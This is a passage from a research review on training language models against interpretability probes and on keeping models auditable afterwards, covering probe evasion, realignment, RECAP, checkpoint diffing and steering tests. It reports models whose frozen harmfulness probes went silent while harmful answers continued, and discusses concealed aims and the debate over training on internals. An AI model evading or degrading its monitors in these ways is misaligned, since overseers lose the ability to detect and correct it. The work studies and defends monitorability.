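Here zₖ(hₜ) is the score that probe k gives to the hidden state at token t, and a positive score means harmful or dishonest. The penalty is 3 for a score of 2, 1 for a score of 0, and zero for a score of −1 or lower, so the probe term stops lowering a token's score once it reaches −1. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how far the trained model's next-token predictions have moved from the original model's, and β sets its weight. It is computed only on ordinary, harmless conversations, which protects the model's general abilities while allowing its replies to harmful prompts to change.

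The researchers mainly compared a single linear probe with a set of 16 probes that read non-linear features of the hidden state. The set flags a token if any of the 16 does.

### Frozen and updated probes

With frozen probes, the probe part of the loss fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers. Their average harmfulness on 100 test prompts stayed above 0.40 on the StrongREJECT scale, which runs from 0 for a useless answer to 1 for fully usable help. Updating the probes throughout training sharply reduced harmfulness. The table shows harmfulness on 40 prompts from ClearHarm, which was not used in training, and the AUC of a new linear probe fitted to each model after training.

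| Model | Probes in the loss | Harmfulness | Refit probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | One linear, frozen | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B | One linear, updated | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 non-linear, frozen | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 16 non-linear, updated | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal ablated | None | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal ablated | One linear, frozen | 0.53 | 0.90 |
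| Llama 3 8B, refusal ablated | One linear, updated | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal ablated | 16 non-linear, frozen | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal ablated | 16 non-linear, updated | 0.05 | 0.87 |

The frozen linear probe failed because its scores for both harmful and harmless replies fell until even the harmful ones were below the alarm threshold, although the two classes stayed separable. Shire and Kim saw a milder version of this after ordinary updates, when probes kept their AUC but missed more harmful prompts. The updated linear probes rotated by up to 90 degrees during training as they followed the changing hidden states.

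The replies became less harmful, but they were often poor. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the trained models' responses. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model said a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other replies looked like compliance but contained only placeholders, and a large share, especially from Mistral, broke down into repetition or fragments. The loss rewards hidden states that a probe scores as harmless, but it doesn't measure whether the model answers a harmful request well.

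The improvement was also easy to undo. Fine-tuning the Llama model trained against 16 updated probes on 400 harmless conversations raised its harmfulness from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning raised the harmfulness of standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its original refusal training, only from 0.11 to 0.12. Probe training had evidently left the model able to comply with harmful requests and only weakly suppressed that ability.

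The honesty results look better. On 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says it believes, Qwen3-14B's honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, 0.70 with 16 non-linear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear ones. Its replies stayed coherent. These figures are probably a little too high, because they come from the training step with the best honesty score on the same 100 prompts. Probes for dishonesty that were refit after training had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training.

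### Why updating did not erase the concept

A probe that keeps adapting resembles Elazar and Goldberg's adversary, which removed some of the information it tracked. But Elazar and Goldberg computed their loss on the labelled examples, whereas the newer study used its labelled examples only to fit the probes and computed the probe loss only on the model's own replies. A model can lower that loss by writing harmless text, while its hidden states still differ between the labelled harmful and harmless text.

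Making a model's hidden states for harmful and harmless text identical would not reliably lower the loss. Fitting a probe to equal amounts of each would not push its score for either class below −1, and at a score of 0 the loss on every token would still be 1. However, the loss has no term that preserves the distinction.

Training was also short, at no more than 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. Even so, there are slight signs of damage. Training against 16 non-linear probes lowered the refit AUC for harmfulness by 0.02 to 0.04 on both models, whether the probes were frozen, updated or fitted from scratch after every step. With 250 test examples per class, an AUC of 0.88 has a standard error of about 0.016, so any one of these drops could be chance. It is less likely that all six are, although the tests share examples and so are not independent. Fitting probes from scratch after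 every step also made some later layers harder to read, which the AUC at the best layer does not show.

### What the refit probes were reading

The refit probes are evidence that the trained models still encode whether a piece of text is harmful or dishonest. This is a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that their training leaves overseers able to monitor a model. In the table, the refit AUC is almost the same for a Mistral model that scores 0.61 for harmfulness and one that scores 0.06. The AUC measures how well a probe can use the model's hidden states to recognise harmful text, and is little evidence of how the model tends to behave.

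The main test also used held-out text from the same source as the text used to fit the probes. For dishonesty, this was a set of lies from the Liars' Bench collection that models had been instructed to tell. Such lies are relatively easy to detect. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that existing detectors fail on some kinds of lie in that collection, especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie. In that paper's experiments on four larger models, access to more hidden layers did not always help an auditor detect kinds of lie that were missing from the probe's training data.

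Harmfulness probes did well on three other datasets, with AUCs of 0.91 to 1.00. But on MASK, where the models lie under pressure rather than on instruction, the dishonesty probe scored only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. The probe was already weak at detecting these lies, and training made it only slightly worse. None of these tests involved a model with a concealed aim, so they can't show whether a model would reveal one.

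In one example from the study, the trained Llama model wrote a harmless dessert recipe in place of bomb instructions, and a freshly fitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb" in that recipe. The researchers see this as evidence that the harmful concept is still detectable. It could equally mean that the probe reacts to an alarming word whatever the text is about.

Even when a probe can read information from a model, intervening on that information may not change the model's behavior. Ablating refusal directions in the finished models changed the harmfulness of those trained against updated probes by only −0.03 to +0.07, while the same procedure raised standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76. This difference is not good evidence that the trained models resist ablation, because the procedure searches for the ablation that leaves the fewest refusals. These models hardly ever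 refuse, so the search had little basis for choosing one ablation over another. A better test, which the study does not include, would steer the trained models along the refitted harmfulness direction and record a dose-response curve.

### Probes that only choose or grade text

In the experiments so far, gradients passed through the probe into the model's hidden states. A developer can instead use a probe to choose training examples or to compute a reward, which puts less direct pressure on those states.

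Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried both arrangements on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, using toxic comments from online discussions. In supervised fine-tuning on the comments, they added a frozen probe's toxicity score to the loss:

loss = ordinary language-modelling loss + λ × probe's estimate of toxicity

In the other arrangement, the original model wrote five replies to each comment. A probe picked the least and most toxic of the five, and DPO trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. For comparison, another version used an ordinary text classifier to pick the pairs. About 22 to 23% of the original model's replies were toxic.

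| Training | Toxic replies | AUC of probe used in training | AUC of refit probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no probe in the loss | 38% | 0.974 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.957 |
| DPO, text classifier picks pairs | 11% | – | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe picks pairs | 14% | 0.977 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes pick pairs | 15% | 0.987 | 0.992 |

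In the first row, the third column gives the AUC of a probe that was not used in training. When a probe was added to the loss, its AUC fell slightly, but a refit probe did about as well as the one from fine-tuning without a probe, or better. Adding the probe reduced toxicity only slightly, from 38% to 35%.

Surprisingly, toxicity became hardest to read in the model trained without a probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with probe-picked pairs encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. But the probe picked the pairs before training began, so the DPO loss depended only on text in both cases. The difference could also be noise. If Wehner and Fritz measured the AUC on the same 100 replies they used to measure toxicity, the classifier-trained model's AUC of 0.770 rests on only 11 toxic replies and has a standard error of about 0.09. They ran each method once and describe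 the results as noisy. They also warn that a trained model may still represent toxic content internally while writing something milder, which their measurements could not detect.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) separated the probe further from the model being trained. They used reinforcement learning to teach Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct its own false claims. Part of the reward came from probes that read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could therefore change the probes' scores only by changing what it wrote.

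After 360 training steps, the model made 10% fewer false claims on its own, and 58% fewer when probes also prompted it to correct itself. Prasad and colleagues then ran the reward probes on the trained model's hidden states and used them to select the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The corrections succeeded about as often as when the probes ran on the original copy. The evidence comes from a single run, and Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might lead the model to evade the probes.

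Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, gives a general reason why such a separation could help. Training undermines a probe most directly when it changes the states the probe reads, so a reward signal that can't change those states has no direct way to make the probe less accurate. Byrnes compares the separation to compassion, in which a person's feelings depend on whether they believe a friend is suffering. On this account, the wish to feel better doesn't directly rewrite the belief, because the brain updates beliefs and desires in different ways. The protection is incomplete, because if a model happens to deceive in a way the probe misses, the reward will make that deception more common.

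### The most forbidden technique

Byrnes proposes this only as an exception, and otherwise agrees with Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who argued against all such training in "The Most Forbidden Technique" in March 2025. In the passage Byrnes quotes, Mowshowitz says that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the method that produced it or on the tools for analysing that method. Overseers use those tools to detect misbehaviour. Training on them teaches the model to defeat them, so overseers can no longer see what they most need to see. "Those bits of optimization pressure from [T] are precious," Mowshowitz writes, where T is the analysis tool.

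Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, answers this view after critics attacked Goodfire, where Prasad and colleagues work, for investing in such methods. Nanda's definition of these methods includes adding a steering vector during training, so the dispute also covers preventative steering. Nanda argues that every training signal, including a score for the model's output, is an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Hidden states may capture things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Nanda sees no reason in principle to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals, and thinks experiments should decide which does more damage.

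Nanda also argues that training tends to produce whatever is easiest for the model to learn, so an imperfect probe may be good enough if good behaviour is easier to learn than a way around the probe. Nanda does not yet trust any lie detector, and so questions how much overseers stand to lose.

In the best objection among the replies to Nanda's post, a commenter argues that developers who train on behaviour can still examine a model's written reasoning and then its hidden states. If they train on the hidden states and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no deeper level to check to find out whether the model improved or only became harder to read. Nanda replies that interpretability has many tools, and others may still work when linear probes fail. The commenter also worries that companies will probably adopt a useful method unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehaviour.

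The experiments with frozen and updated probes support parts of both positions. A frozen probe stopped detecting harmful replies while the model kept producing them, as Mowshowitz would predict. Nanda had guessed that a new probe would work after training against a frozen one, and it did. But Nanda also expected regular refitting to do more damage, by teaching models to make their hidden states hard for any probe to read. Over 50 steps, harmfulness stayed readable at the best layer, and refitting made the training effective. Nanda was predicting the eventual effect, so such a short experiment can't refute the prediction.

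Mowshowitz's argument is weakest for properties such as toxicity, where people can label examples by reading them and then fit a new probe. It is much stronger for concealed aims. To fit a new probe for a concealed aim, an auditor would need some other way to identify examples of the model acting on it. If training has made the only available probe unreliable, the auditor may have no way to do that.

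## What keeps a model auditable after such training?

An auditor who has no labelled examples for refitting a probe may still be able to use the old one. If training has only moved the property within the hidden state, the auditor can map the new hidden states back to the old ones and apply the old probe to the result. This method works well after ordinary fine-tuning, but it restores only the auditor's ability to read the property. Preserving the information itself and the auditor's ability to steer the model requires other measures, and there is less evidence that they work.

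### Translating new hidden states for an old probe

Duan calls the repair label-free realignment. Both versions of the model read the same unlabelled prompts, and for each layer Duan fits a map A that turns the new hidden state into an approximation of the old one:

A·h_new(x) ≈ h_old(x)

The frozen probe then scores A·h_new(x) instead of h_new(x). If fine-tuning has moved a signal from the first hidden value to the second, A moves it back. The same map A can be used for every probe at that layer.

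Duan tried this in 216 cells. In 105 of them the probe had not decayed enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the typical result was much better. The privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15 and returned to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Shuffling the pairs of hidden states or replacing the fitted map with a random rotation made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between the two models.

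Realignment can't restore erased content. The map takes only the new hidden state as input, so if that state is the same whether or not a prompt is manipulative, the translated state is the same too. Realignment can't restore lost steerability either, because only the probe receives the translated state, and the model's later layers still respond weakly to the original. An auditor could translate a steering vector in the other direction, as *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) does with sentiment vectors between separately fine-tuned copies of one model. That would correct for drift, but the lower output weight would still weaken the effect of a correctly translated vector.

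Realignment could also hide a real change. Suppose fine-tuning made a model more likely to deceive on every prompt and shifted all its hidden states along the deception direction. A map with a constant term would subtract that shift, and the old probe would score the new model the same as the old one. Duan's monitors avoid this problem because they detect properties of the prompt, which fine-tuning doesn't change, but realignment is risky for monitors that detect properties of the model itself.

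The evidence that realignment repairs ordinary drift is good, since Dingeto also found this in much smaller models. No one has tried realignment on a model trained to absorb interventions. It should work after noise training, which in theory leaves the information in place.

### Training the model to keep chosen content readable

A developer who expects training to erase something can add an objective that preserves it. Dingeto does this with RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), which attaches small linear classifiers, called heads, to one layer and trains them together with the model:

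loss = language-modelling loss + w × heads' prediction error

The number w sets how much the heads' error counts in the training loss. That error stays low only while the hidden state holds the answers in a linearly readable form, so training pushes the model to keep them there. Because the answers come from outside the model, dropping them from the hidden state raises the loss, whereas a model could satisfy Dingeto's reconstruction penalty by dropping content.

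Dingeto tested RECAP on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, during 500 million tokens of further training. The heads had to predict which of 64 chosen words had occurred shortly before, and which token stood eight positions back. New probes for the chosen words then reached an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in a copy trained without heads. Training with the heads raised language-modelling loss by 0.010 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 1% on average. With three runs of each kind, the 95% interval is −0.015 to 0.034, so the true increase could be zero or three times as large. With 512 chosen words, the increase was between 0.14 and 0.20 nats.

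The heads' own accuracy is not a reliable measure of success. In an early version with 512 words, the heads had low error because they predicted "absent" every time, and most words are absent from most passages. Fresh probes could extract no additional information. Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present solved this.

Someone has to choose the content in advance. Dingeto used probes to catch false claims about which words a passage contained. For the 64 chosen words, RECAP raised the AUC from 0.729 to 0.993. For the next 64 words on the list, it gave no advantage (0.66 with RECAP, 0.70 without). The heads also need correct answers to train on. A program can check whether a word has occurred, but nobody has a comparable source of labels for concealed aims.

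The protection also fades if training continues without the heads. After 250 such steps, the AUC for the chosen words fell from about 0.99 to 0.84, and after 2,000 it was close to that of the copy that never had heads. Applying the heads at every tenth step kept the AUC between 0.85 and 0.90. If a developer's late-stage training teaches a model to absorb interventions, the developer would therefore have to keep using the heads throughout that stage.

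RECAP has not been tested in that setting, and it could conflict directly with the training. In activation consistency training, a head that had to detect the wrapper would work against the matching loss at the same tokens. Placing the head on the wrapper's own tokens, where the matching loss doesn't apply, would avoid this. RECAP also doesn't help with steering. Replacing the hidden state at the supervised site barely changed the model's behaviour, so the model can store the chosen content there without using it.

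### Keeping an earlier checkpoint

Realignment requires a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from before the training. A checkpoint can also show what the training did when the auditor has no probe for it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

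δ = average of [h_after(x) − h_before(x)]

They then steered the fine-tuned model with δ. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, one steered model that had been trained on false facts about baking gave a method for baking cakes. An AI agent that saw such results identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it in 39%, although it could ask ten times as many questions.

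This comparison should reveal compensation, because a constant opposite shift moves the average hidden state, as it did in Grant and colleagues' models. But it may miss invariance, because later layers can respond less to a direction without any change in the average state before them. A δ close to zero therefore doesn't show that a model is still steerable.

Mixing in other data weakens the traces considerably. Minder and colleagues saw a clear reduction after adding one pretraining text for every ten fine-tuning texts. When the amounts were equal, no agent's average score exceeded the score for naming the broad topic. With twice as much pretraining text as fine-tuning text, steering with δ had almost no effect beyond the baseline. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Developers usually train on broad mixtures, so an auditor of a commercial model should expect far less than 91%.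 Keeping checkpoints is still worthwhile, because realignment and matched controls depend on them.

### Limiting what the model learns to ignore

Nobody has shown how to restore lost steerability, so the developer's best option is to limit the loss. The narrowest tested approach is in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024). During fine-tuning on harmful requests, the researchers removed the refusal direction from the hidden states at random and trained the model to refuse anyway. They recomputed the direction every four steps. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on Llama 3 8B. Sheshadri and colleagues' model represents general latent adversarial training.

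| Attack | Original model | General latent training | Refusal direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating the refusal direction | 53.3% | 45.0% | 10.4% |
| Computed suffix (GCG) | 27.1% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| Prompts written by another model (PAIR) | 29.9% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| Evolved prompts (AutoDAN) | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Prompts written by people | 7.1% | 6.3% | 5.5% |

On the four attacks that use only text, the narrow method did better than the general one on two and worse on two, so restricting the training to one direction reduced robustness only a little overall. The narrow method also needed about a tenth as much computation. The comparison is not matched, because the general model was an existing release with its own training data.

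Ablating the refusal direction is the simplest way to find out what a model would say if it didn't refuse, but in the first row it mostly stopped working. It still largely worked after general latent training. Auditors may not lose this ability entirely, since Merchan and colleagues could still suppress refusal after similar training by removing more directions.

Whether other directions stayed usable is unknown, because the researchers ablated only refusal. A developer who uses broader disturbances could protect a direction r that auditors need, such as the one for being tested, by removing it from each disturbance d:

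d → d − r(r·d)

In the toy network, a value that receives no noise keeps its full output weight. However, an attacker with the weights could then push along r as easily as the auditor. This risk seems acceptable for the model's sense of being tested, but no one has tried leaving that sense free of noise during training.

Another option is to disturb only one layer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that disturbing several layers typically worked better, so this probably makes the model less robust, though they don't say by how much. The model can also respond less to anything an auditor adds before the disturbed layer, because the addition has to pass through that layer, while later layers may stay responsive. This favours disturbing an early layer if auditors steer in the middle of the network, where ablation still worked on Abbas and colleagues' Llama 2.

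### What to record when steering

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, define steerability as the slope of a score difference against steering strength. The difference is the model's raw score for the answer that shows a behaviour minus its raw score for the opposite answer. Shifts that can't be seen in refusal rates near 100% are also visible in raw scores.

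They also looked for properties of the hidden states that predict the slope. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖v‖² / (spread of positive examples + spread of negative examples)

where v is the difference of means and each spread is the total variance within a class. Across 38 datasets and several layers, SNR correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82 in six models. Whether a higher SNR causes better steering is unclear.

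SNR is measured at the site where the auditor adds the vector, so changes in later layers don't affect it. If steerability falls after training and SNR doesn't, the later layers have probably become less responsive. If both fall, the signal at the site has weakened relative to the noise. In the toy network, a signal that grows to overcome noise would raise SNR while weakening the old vector's effect.

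An auditor must test a wide range of steering doses. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models and sorted them by whether the steering was too weak, successful, or so strong that the answer no longer addressed the prompt coherently. The success rate rose with the dose and then fell, and the useful range differed greatly between concepts. On two of the models, probe vectors needed about 20 times the multiplier of difference-of-means vectors. An auditor who tests only a few familiar doses could easily miss the useful range after training has moved it.

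Fan and colleagues also compared steered and unsteered hidden states for the same tokens, measuring at several layers how large the difference was and how closely it followed the steering vector. A classifier trained mainly on these measurements predicted the outcome for new concepts with an F1 score of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect. After absorption training, the same measurements could show where the effect disappears. If the difference shrinks soon after the steered layer in the trained model but not in the control, later layers are cancelling the vector. If the difference persists to the last layer but the answer doesn't change, the effect is lost in the final step.

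### A before-and-after test

No study has run all of the following on one model, but every part exists somewhere in the literature.

1. Choose the properties to test and set some probes, vectors and prompts aside, so that training never uses them. Check that each vector works on the starting model, at several layers.
2. Train at least three copies with the disturbance and three without, using the same starting weights, data and number of steps. Keep the starting checkpoint.
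3. Run the frozen probes and record both the AUC and the alarm rate at the old threshold. Then refit the probes with equal numbers of labels and test them on held-out examples.
4. Steer with the original vector and a re-estimated one, in both directions, raising the dose until the text breaks down. Record the slope, the result without steering, and the SNR.
5. Run causal traces with noise and with swapped subjects, and compare the total effects before looking at any map.
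6. Compare the disturbed copies with the controls, and treat a difference as real only if it exceeds the spread between runs.

The check in step 1 is necessary because some vectors never worked. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that on three of four tasks, difference-of-means vectors pushed behaviour the wrong way at most layers. Keeping some auditing tools out of training matters because training can make the probes it uses unreliable, as happened to the frozen probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. Wehner and Fritz recommend several runs and larger test sets. Glass and colleagues add that developers should recheck steered behaviour after any later training.

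Refit probes have a further trap. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that the weight a linear regression probe gives to each main direction of variation is

weight = covariance with the property / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Suppose one direction has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1, and another hardly varies, with a variance of 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001. Without regularisation the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe mostly follows the meaningless direction. With λ/n = 0.1 they are about 0.48 and 0.01.

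The effect was large in Llama-2-7B, where Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for people's birth years. The unregularised probe had the lowest error on its training data, but replacing the hidden state's component along its direction with another person's did not move the model's answer towards that person's decade. The same swap along a regularised probe's direction roughly halved the answer's error relative to that decade. Held-out accuracy is enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether information survives, but an auditor who wants to steer along a probe's direction should choose λ by how well the intervention works.

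### A worked example

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chat model with noise added at one layer, and an auditor tests it for sycophancy. The frozen probe had an AUC of 0.94 on the starting model. The figures in this example are invented, and they are averages over three runs of each kind. Between runs, AUCs differ by up to 0.02 and slopes by up to 0.2.

| Measurement | Control | Noise-trained |
|---|---|---|
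| Frozen probe, AUC | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Refit probe, AUC | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Score difference without steering | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Slope, original vector | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Slope, re-estimated vector | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| SNR | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Dose at which text breaks down | 4 | 4 |
| Total effect, noised subject | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Total effect, swapped subject | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The frozen probe performs worse after training, but it declines equally in the control, so the noise isn't the cause. Refitting the probe restores its performance, which means the representation it reads drifted rather than being erased.

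The noise has changed the effect of steering. The re-estimated vector is nearly as weak as the old one, which rules out drift and rescaling as the main cause, and the unchanged SNR supports this. The score without steering hasn't moved, so there is no sign of compensation. The remaining explanations in the earlier diagnostic table are a lower output weight and partial rerouting. The auditor repeats the sweep at five other layers and finds slopes of 40 to 50% of the control's at each, so no single layer has taken over, though the signal could have spread across several.

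The model starts to prefer the sycophantic answer when the score difference reaches zero. With the re-estimated vector, this takes a dose of 1.5 in the control and 3.3 in the noise-trained model. Both doses are below 4, so the auditor can still steer the noise-trained model, but with a much smaller margin before the text breaks down.

After such training, causal tracing with noise is nearly useless, but swapping the subject still changes the answer as much as before, so the auditor can trace with swapped subjects instead.

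For sycophancy, the model remains auditable if the auditor refits the probe, recalibrates the doses and stops tracing with noise. Either of two other results would change that conclusion. If the text broke down at a dose of 3, the auditor would have lost steering at this layer in practice, and the developer would need to retrain with a narrower disturbance. If the refit probe scored 0.70 while the control stayed at 0.95, the noise training would have removed much of the information from that site. The auditor would then have to look for it at other layers and tokens. If it was missing there too, the developer would have to retrain from the saved checkpoint with an objective that preserves it.
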